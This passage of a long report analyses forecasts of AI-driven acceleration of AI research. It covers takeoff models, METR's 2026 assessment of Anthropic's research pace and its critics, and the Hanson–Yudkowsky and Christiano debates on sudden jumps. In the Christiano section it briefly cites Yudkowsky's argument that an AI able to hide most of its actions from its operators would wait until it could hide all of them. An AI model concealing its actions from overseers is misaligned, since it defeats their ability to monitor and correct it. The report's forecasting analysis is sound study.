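Multiplied together, these factors come to about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, which makes the total distance 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this distance as 6 to 16 years of progress.

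The largest factor comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, counting one a second. By that rule, a much smaller network with far more data could do as well with four to five orders of magnitude less compute. But the rule describes Transformers trained on text, and nobody knows whether anything similar holds for brains. Even the low end of the total range exceeds the 22,000-fold gain (a little over four orders of magnitude) from 2012 to 2023, which researchers have had trouble explaining. Davidson and Houlden single out this input as especially uncertain.

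### How a ceiling turns growth into an S-curve

To include the limit, Davidson and Houlden lower r by a fixed amount each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. The time per doubling changes according to

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

Suppose the ceiling is 20 doublings away, r starts at 2, p is 0.3 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling lowers r by 0.1. The doublings get shorter until r reaches 1, halfway to the ceiling, when they take about 15 days each. Then they get longer, and the twentieth takes more than four months. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, software efficiency follows an S-shaped curve.

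Under this rule, progress accelerates for a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to the limit, using the starting value of r. With the median inputs, that is a sixth of the distance, or less than two of the eleven orders of magnitude. With r at 3.6, it is about eight of the eleven. *GATE* also has a ceiling, but it multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance that remains, so the ceiling slows growth from the start. Davidson and Houlden accept that their rule could be badly wrong, because returns might collapse far from the limit or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of it.

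### What the simulations found

The results compare software progress after automation with recent progress from hardware and software combined:

| Version | 3+ years of progress in 1 year | 10+ years in 1 year | 3+ years in 4 months | 10+ years in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With time for retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With a gradual run-up | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

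Davidson and Houlden round their main one-year results to 60 and 20 percent. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came three years after ChatGPT. Using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden suggest that six years of progress could turn 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed into 30 million much more capable ones working at 120 times human speed.

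The one-year results depend mostly on the assumed initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and fitting ten years into one requires it to improve 20 times as fast. If software kept its initial speed, with no feedback, the chances of exceeding those thresholds would be 60 and 17 percent, almost the same as in the full simulation, because the simulations that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down. The four-month results depend much more on feedback, since a constant speed would give chances of only 21 percent and zero.

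Retraining makes little difference here because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, which dampens both slowdowns and accelerations. The gradual version starts earlier, when software is further from its limits, and uses a median r of 1.7. Fitting 30 years of progress into one year would take about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or an entirely new approach to AI.

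### AI 2027 and its successor

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over a few years. For the research behind it, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI or additional training compute, and how much AI would shorten that time:

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human-only time to the next milestone |
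|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | |

Work that would take humans 19 years takes about four months as the AI speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold. The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year, but the 80 percent interval runs from three months to more than 70 years. For the last step alone, the time humans would need without AI could be anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years. These ranges show how much of the forecast is guesswork. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the one-year median at about 20 percent.

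Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which lets compute keep growing and includes research compute as an input. It focuses on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Takeoff is fastest when AI's taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. With median inputs, taste improves too slowly for that, and each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes 20 percent longer than the last. In AI 2027, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of the new model's simulations.

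With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of AI automating all coding, and 43 percent within three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30 and 60 percent, largely because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

The new model also pushed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder three to five years later. Up to two of those years came from changing how the model treats AI's effect on research speed before that milestone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that the old version had accidentally assumed that a permanent doubling of research productivity would double the growth rate of software forever, even as ideas got harder to find. The forecast changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence about AI.

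*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a mid-2026 version that simulates the training runs needed to put software improvements to use. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, unlike in Davidson and Houlden's simulations. One of the forecasters also allows a 25 percent chance that unknown delays would stretch the shortest takeoffs to at least six months. The forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The update also estimates that AI has so far progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027.

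METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters with eight. In most of its simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. These results do not require AI to fully automate coding or have superhuman research taste. The model assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, although OpenAI's spending projections imply slower compute growth from about 2028.

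### The case that acceleration would soon stop

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reach a much lower estimate in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They use the manufacturing estimate of σ, about 0.7, and calculate that a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency improved tenfold. They also point out that programming libraries, laboratory equipment and language models have already automated much research work without dramatically accelerating science.

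Erdil and Barnett expect AI to accelerate growth mainly by doing ordinary work. They attribute only about 20 percent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 to research and development, and note that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. More output would pay for more chips, so hardware and software would keep advancing together. But they admit that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research and that it could be 1 or higher.

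Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about σ, software could keep improving after a tenfold gain. A σ of 0.7 limits the pace of research to about six times today's. If software had been improving threefold a year and ideas got no harder to find, a year at six times that pace would make it about 700 times as efficient (3⁶). Harder ideas would reduce that figure, perhaps by a lot, but progress could still be rapid after it stopped accelerating. Davidson and Houlden set σ at 1, and their median initial speed-up of 8 is already above the limit implied by Erdil and Barnett's value.

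### What moves the results, and what is missing

Nobody has put all these models through the same sensitivity test, but their structure and published results show roughly what each depends on:

| Model | Main result | Most important assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AGI in 2040; three years to cross the gap | Growth of hardware and software for the date; size of the gap for takeoff |
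| *GATE* | AGI in 2034 | Compute needed for full automation; size of the gap for takeoff |
| Davidson and Houlden | About 60% for 3 years of progress in one, 20% for 10 | Initial speed-up, which depends on substitution; returns and the ceiling for the largest bursts |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | About one year to superintelligence | Returns to research |
| AI Futures Model | 26% within a year, 43% within three | Returns to research, mainly through taste |
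| Erdil and Barnett | Acceleration ends before a tenfold gain | Substitution |

None of these models explicitly includes software innovations that become more valuable as training compute grows. *GATE* lists this omission among its limitations. The latest AI Futures Model adds the effects of compute and software separately, so a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Davidson and Houlden account for the problem only through a single discount, reducing r from 3 to 1.7. If most past gains depended on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, models without such a discount overestimate how far software could improve on fixed hardware. They may also underestimate how much it would improve if AI companies kept adding chips.

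The models also leave out Trammell's proposed limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. GATE leaves out data too, while the AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks this assumption makes the model's forecasts somewhat too early.

Finally, Davidson and Houlden assume that progress follows smooth trends, so they expect to have underestimated the chances of extreme outcomes in both directions. Superhuman AI could discover a radically better approach, or the current approach could stop working soon after AI takes over the research.

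## What has happened since AI began doing AI research

Forecasters have mostly had to guess how much AI would speed up AI research, because the laboratories publish little about their own pace. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave them an observation to check their guesses against. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate and attributed most of the increase to AI. Anthropic's chip supply was also growing fast, so the result doesn't show what software can do alone, and two critics have offered explanations in which AI plays a much smaller part.

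### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

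Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, a figure taken from METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). In METR's main analysis, this is 1.9 times the earlier rate.

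| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models, and the result also depends on an assumption about how widely tasks are spread in difficulty. A model that solves a few more of the hardest tasks has improved a great deal if those tasks are far apart in difficulty, but only a little if they are close together. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions METR tried fitted the data about equally well.

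METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the increase look bigger than it was.

Results from unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from public releases alone that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued as before. Including the internal models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay fitted both a jump and a change of slope to the chart, the new slope was still 1.63 times the old one.

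METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

### Who gets the credit, and who can check

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the increase, an estimate it considered subjective and substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured a "non-AI factor" that is redacted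 in the public version.

AI was still mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this finding significant despite the gaps in the evidence.

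Those gaps are large because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

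An outsider can therefore examine at least part of the case for a doubling, but has to take the 80 percent almost entirely on trust. There are some grounds for that trust. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said that it did not adequately support its conclusion, so the evaluators were evidently willing to displease the company hosting them. They also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it.

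Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in its safety policy. Its private report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

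### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, drew the most dramatic conclusion from it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than twofold.

If training compute has kept to its old growth rate, software must supply the whole acceleration. Suppose software used to supply a share s of the doublings in effective compute. To double the overall pace, software has to improve faster by a factor of

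1 + 1/s.

The factor is 3 if s was one half and 2.5 if s was two-thirds. Cotra gives this range, then lowers the bottom end to 2 because the acceleration may be smaller than it looks and AI may not have caused all of it.

The next step is from software to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and research compute matter equally:

software progress = labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5.

If research compute also stays on its old trend, labour has to rise 4- to 9-fold, the square of the software speed-up.

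Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks AI's help might need to increase about 10-fold after several months, but stresses that substantially more or less is plausible.

A 10-fold increase here means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast. This is much more useful than having ten times as many researchers. With the exponents that Davidson and Houlden used, 0.5 for speed and 0.3 for numbers, Anthropic would need about 46 times its staff to get the same benefit. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have matched that benefit.

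The squaring in the second step makes the answer extremely sensitive to METR's estimate. The following figures assume that software used to supply half of progress and that AI caused the whole acceleration, and leave out the extra allowance for harder ideas:

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

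All four speed-ups are within the range that METR said would not surprise it. With a formula in which labour is harder to substitute for compute (σ = 0.71), software speed-ups of 2 to 3 times require 5 to 23 times the labour, instead of 4 to 9 times.

Cotra finds some support in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Staff voted with emoji reactions, however, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is indeed naive, because the slope of the index behind it could have risen by anything from 10 to 190 percent. But people who expected little acceleration have also done badly. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only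 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Code, surveys and the speed of researchers

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have a poor record. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. In its May review, METR gave the unreliability of such estimates as one reason to discount Anthropic's survey of its own staff, along with the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

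METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged the data unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were therefore probably missing, which would make the measured speed-up too small. Some participants ran several agents at once, so the time they recorded for each task was not an accurate measure of how long it took. The refusals suggest that many programmers value AI, but they do not show how much it speeds up their work.

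Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. In another test, in which a model has to make training code run faster, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

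None of these figures is a rate of research progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the 8-fold rise in code might imply for one. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that research output depends on

code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

Eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. Kwa then asked what happens if coding is a better or worse substitute for other work than this formula implies, with researchers free to change how they spend their time. The answer hardly moves:

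| How easily coding replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If coding is a poor substitute for their other work, researchers move their time to that work, and producing eight times the code would take an enormous speed-up in coding. If it is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel.

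The starting point of this analysis is less secure than the rest, because AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, lowers the estimated researcher speed-up to about 2.1. People also write code they would not have bothered with before. A colleague who read Kwa's draft thought that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it nearly worthless, which would leave a speed-up of about 1.6. Kwa still considers a speed-up above 2 likely and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

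By Cotra's formula, 2.5 times the labour makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast. If software used to supply half of all progress, the overall pace rises by only about 30 percent. For the overall pace to have doubled, AI must have become far more useful between the spring and October, it must help greatly with work other than coding, or something besides labour must have sped up. The new internal models make the first explanation credible, but a 4-fold rise in usefulness within a few months seems unlikely.

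Public evidence from OpenAI is mostly about how much its researchers use AI. By dprkay's reading of a chart OpenAI published, the heaviest users' spending on AI doubled between 10 July and 15 August, with the 90th-percentile researcher reaching $7,500 a day. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, as dprkay supposes, it comes to nearly $190,000 per working year, and five more doublings would take it to $6 million. OpenAI evidently thinks the help is worth having, but the spending doesn't measure what it gets in return.

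Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories regularly publish measures of how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. It includes a snapshot of each from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolated the company's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead its internal research by mid-2027. One would expect the share of AI-led work to rise before a software intelligence explosion, but it would also rise if AI merely took over tasks that had never held up progress. The measure of compute could be more informative, because the first main objection to METR's conclusion is about compute.

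### More ideas, more chips

Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of AI research left out the compute for experiments, puts that compute at the centre of his criticism of METR. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test would also give them more chips to test them on. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

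software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

The benefit of one more chip then depends only on the ratio of labour to compute:

gain from extra compute = 0.45 × (labour ÷ compute)^0.55.

If AI makes labour K times as productive, the gain from an extra chip rises, so more chips become worth buying. If the price of chips stays constant, the company should keep buying them until compute has also risen K-fold, which restores the original ratio of compute to effective labour. Software progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast.

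Suppose software progress has doubled. If AI caused this alone, it must have raised labour 3.5-fold, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. If the company increased compute by the same factor as labour, each needed only to double. Labour then contributes a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37, which multiply to 2. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55 percent of the increase and compute for 45 percent. Tadepalli divides METR's 80 percent in the same proportions, attributing 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute. The remaining 20 percent is unexplained.

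METR's statement about hardware does not rule this out, because it concerns training compute. METR also did not find a bottleneck in experiments, but Anthropic may have avoided one by supplying more chips. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the argument, one researcher METR interviewed said only ideas and compute still held them back.

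The weak point is the assumption that chips have a constant price. Extra chips for research have to be bought in a tight market or diverted from serving paying customers, so each is likely to cost more than the last. But the price would have to rise very steeply for METR's figure to hold. For 80 percent of the credit shared between AI and compute to belong to AI, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the adjustment that is optimal under the simple model. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that a laboratory would be so slow to reallocate its most precious resource.

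The weights are also debatable, though not in METR's favour. Sensible companies should spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, and AI laboratories spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests that compute should have the larger weight. With the two-thirds weight on compute that Ho and Whitfill guessed, AI's part of the acceleration would fall to about 27 percent.

Tadepalli's argument lacks a measurement of Anthropic's research compute. Total compute spending fits the argument reasonably well. At the long-run growth rate reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, spending would have doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but it more than tripled. However, the total includes the cost of serving customers, whose demand had grown very rapidly. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its research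 compute for each quarter.

METR and Tadepalli are partly answering different questions. If Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made them worth adding, then neither gain would have happened without AI, and a figure like 80 percent is defensible. Tadepalli's division shows how much of the acceleration AI would have produced on the chips the company would have had anyway. His number is more relevant to a software intelligence explosion, which would have to happen without extra hardware.

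### The year that OpenAI sped up

The other main objection is that a leading laboratory had already doubled its pace once, before AI agents were good enough to help much. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) raises it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began that year and now includes a comment on METR's assessment.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with large-scale reinforcement learning. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40 percent around the same time. When nostalgebraist analyzed each developer separately, the acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which were then setting the record, while Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration in 2024.

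Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and looks much the same, with the slope roughly doubling within a short time and a fairly straight line on either side. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so the leading edge of the industry did not speed up twice, to four times its original rate. The simplest explanation, nostalgebraist suggests, is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI did.

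This fits METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers. The baseline starts in March 2024, so for OpenAI it falls almost entirely after the break. If OpenAI, the earlier industry leader, was already progressing at the faster rate, including its models makes Anthropic's later acceleration look smaller.

It also fits the record of public models. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, a score of 153.1, and Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, a score of 162.5. That gain of 9.4 points in 203 days is about 17 points a year, slightly more than the 15 of the preceding period. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 10 to 24. But public frontier models had shown no clear doubling of the rate by June.

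One good reply is that Anthropic released a model that could reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the delayed ingredient would have to be the scale of the reinforcement learning, not the technique. Another is that public models lag behind the internal models METR's estimate depends on. METR itself also said that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and claimed only that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

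METR's reasons for that claim are redacted. The steadiness of Anthropic's new trend is weak evidence that it has a continuing cause rather than a single improvement in training, because OpenAI's faster rate lasted well over a year without much help from agents. A trend that steepened again would be better evidence that AI is speeding up its own improvement, since that loop should produce a rising slope and a late switch to reinforcement learning should not. dprkay suspects that this steepening may have started, with a rate of about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and about 2 times only recently, but the error bars are too wide to tell.

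The reinforcement learning account and METR's are also both limited in the kinds of tasks they cover. Epoch AI cautions that the 2024 acceleration may not have extended to tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and METR restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which do not include deciding which experiment is worth running.

### Software outrunning hardware

By METR's account, Anthropic's software has clearly improved faster than its hardware. If each used to supply half of the doublings in effective compute, and the overall pace doubled while training compute stayed on trend, software now supplies three-quarters of them. This counts against the strictest version of the co-scaling argument, which holds that no input can get far ahead of the others. It does so even if reinforcement learning caused the speedup, because reinforcement learning is also software.

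However, software can outpace growing hardware more easily than it can keep improving without new hardware. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the two conclusions that people have drawn from the episode. He thinks it strongly supports earlier full automation of AI research, because AI is already better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. He thinks it only moderately supports the idea that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

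He considers each link in the feedback loop in turn. More capable AI has added much more research labour than he expected, so the first link is stronger than he thought. The extra labour seems to have produced more research without being limited by compute, which is evidence against the strongest claims about a bottleneck, although compute could still become one later. A given amount of research effort may also bring more progress than he had assumed, since some of the recent gains came from unusually productive reinforcement learning. He adds that a sceptic about the first link has to believe more in the last, because progress did speed up and something must have caused it.

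Tadepalli's objection weakens the middle link most. Davidson assumes that labour growth has accelerated and compute growth has not. If Anthropic gave its researchers extra chips as fast as AI gave them extra ideas, there was no shortage of compute, so the doubling does not show that labour can make up for one. Even on Davidson's reading, the evidence excludes only very low values of σ. At σ = 0.7, with equal weights, research could still go about five times as fast before reaching its ceiling, which is more than the software speed-up of 2.5 to 3 in Cotra's calculation.

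The size of the labour gain matters for the same reason. If Cotra's 10-fold figure is right, the loop is already far stronger than Naam calculated. But if Kwa's 2.5-fold figure is closer and the rest came from chips, hiring and reinforcement learning, the loop may still be too weak to sustain itself.

Davidson also notes that much algorithmic progress may depend on training runs continuing to grow. METR's forecast of no obvious bottleneck is some evidence against this, but it covers only the next year, when Anthropic expects to have many more chips. The company's hardware growth has followed its software progress. Todd calculated in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Better models brought in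 that money, and the companies spent much of it on compute. Co-scaling describes this well, except that the steps have been getting larger.

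## Whether a sudden jump is likely

A sudden jump would bring many years of progress at once. METR found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, which is an acceleration but not a jump. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether AI will make such a jump, mostly about how much progress a single discovery or a single self-improving system could produce.

### One insight or thousands

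In November 2008 Robin Hanson asked readers of his blog to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools are unusually good for making better tools. UberTool keeps its improvements to itself and plans to go on improving until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange that followed.

Douglas Engelbart was the one person Hanson knew of who had come close to trying this. Engelbart understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that an effective tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones,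 and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that he expected the AI revolution to be gradual, with each new technology helping people invent others, as in the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes three ways steady effort can produce sudden results. In a cascade, one improvement makes another possible, as farming led to cities, specialised work and writing. An insight, such as calculus, suddenly makes a whole class of problems easy to solve. A cycle feeds its output back into itself, so a small change in feedback strength can turn a process that dies out into one that grows.

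The example of a cycle is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies away if it causes fewer. Fermi calculated that the reactor would cross this threshold between the 56th layer and the 57th, so a single added layer would turn a reaction that died away into one that grew. The reactor reached an average of 1.0006 further splits per split, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

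But crossing the threshold changed only the growth rate. The reaction's intensity rose continuously, and slowly enough for Fermi to run the reactor for 28 minutes and then shut it down. Similarly, in Jones's growth equation, an r slightly above 1 makes progress accelerate only gradually.

Yudkowsky thought such a gentle outcome unlikely for AI. According to *Hard Takeoff* (2008), an AI that improves its own ability to improve itself should either peter out or go "FOOM", because only a very particular law of diminishing returns would hold it to a pace that people could follow. One commenter objected that in the simplest equation for compound growth the rate can take any value, so no line separates slow from fast. Yudkowsky defended his view in a reply to another reader, saying that most possible rates are far too slow or far too fast to match human timescales. That is a fair starting point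 for someone who knows nothing about the rate, but there is now some evidence about it. AI has contributed to AI research for more than a year, and people can still follow the results.

By 2011 Hanson had reduced the dispute to how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. His post *Debating Yudkowsky* (Overcoming Bias, 2011) gives several reasons to expect few powerful ones. Studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements. Veteran AI researchers generally believed that new architectures were rearrangements of old ones. Most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously. Hanson expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power.

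Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what human evolution shows. People and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, yet only people build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky took this as weak evidence that a few last changes can make a mind far more powerful, though he admitted that several million years allowed time for many changes. Hanson attributed the difference to culture. Language let people pass on discoveries precisely, and a species gains little from culture until it has enough of it. Both explanations involve a threshold, but language models may already have passed Hanson's, because their training starts with the accumulated writing of human culture.

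### A slightly worse version first

The best-known version of the argument for continuity is in Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. He expects this largely because developers compete for profit. If one developer can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker system and made enormous profits from it.

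Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than past growth.

The definition does not test for jumps. Extending an example from a comment in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, people produce 100 units a year, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 units to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced only about one unit, so the total was about 101. The total therefore roughly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow under the definition.

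Now suppose AI output grows tenfold a year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 12.5 units to 125. In the four years before that, the total rose by only about 12 percent. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential curve.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky responded to the essay section by section (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that a slightly worse AI would exist but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. He argued that a system built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the ability, and that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used few new techniques but still broke the trend in Go.

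He added that the world also has thresholds. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait to act until it could hide all of them. Other abilities have little effect until a separate obstacle goes away. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if bureaucracy causes nearly all the delay.

Christiano answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could change abruptly, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had nevertheless produced a fairly small change to an ape's brain that was enough for physics and engineering. He concluded that such changes must exist and that AI developers might come across one.

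Human evolution shows that a mind can gain a wide range of abilities from a limited set of changes, but nobody was looking for half-finished versions to invest in. Companies that constantly test their models and sell whatever works are much more likely to find intermediate versions, if such versions exist.

### How the predictions have fared

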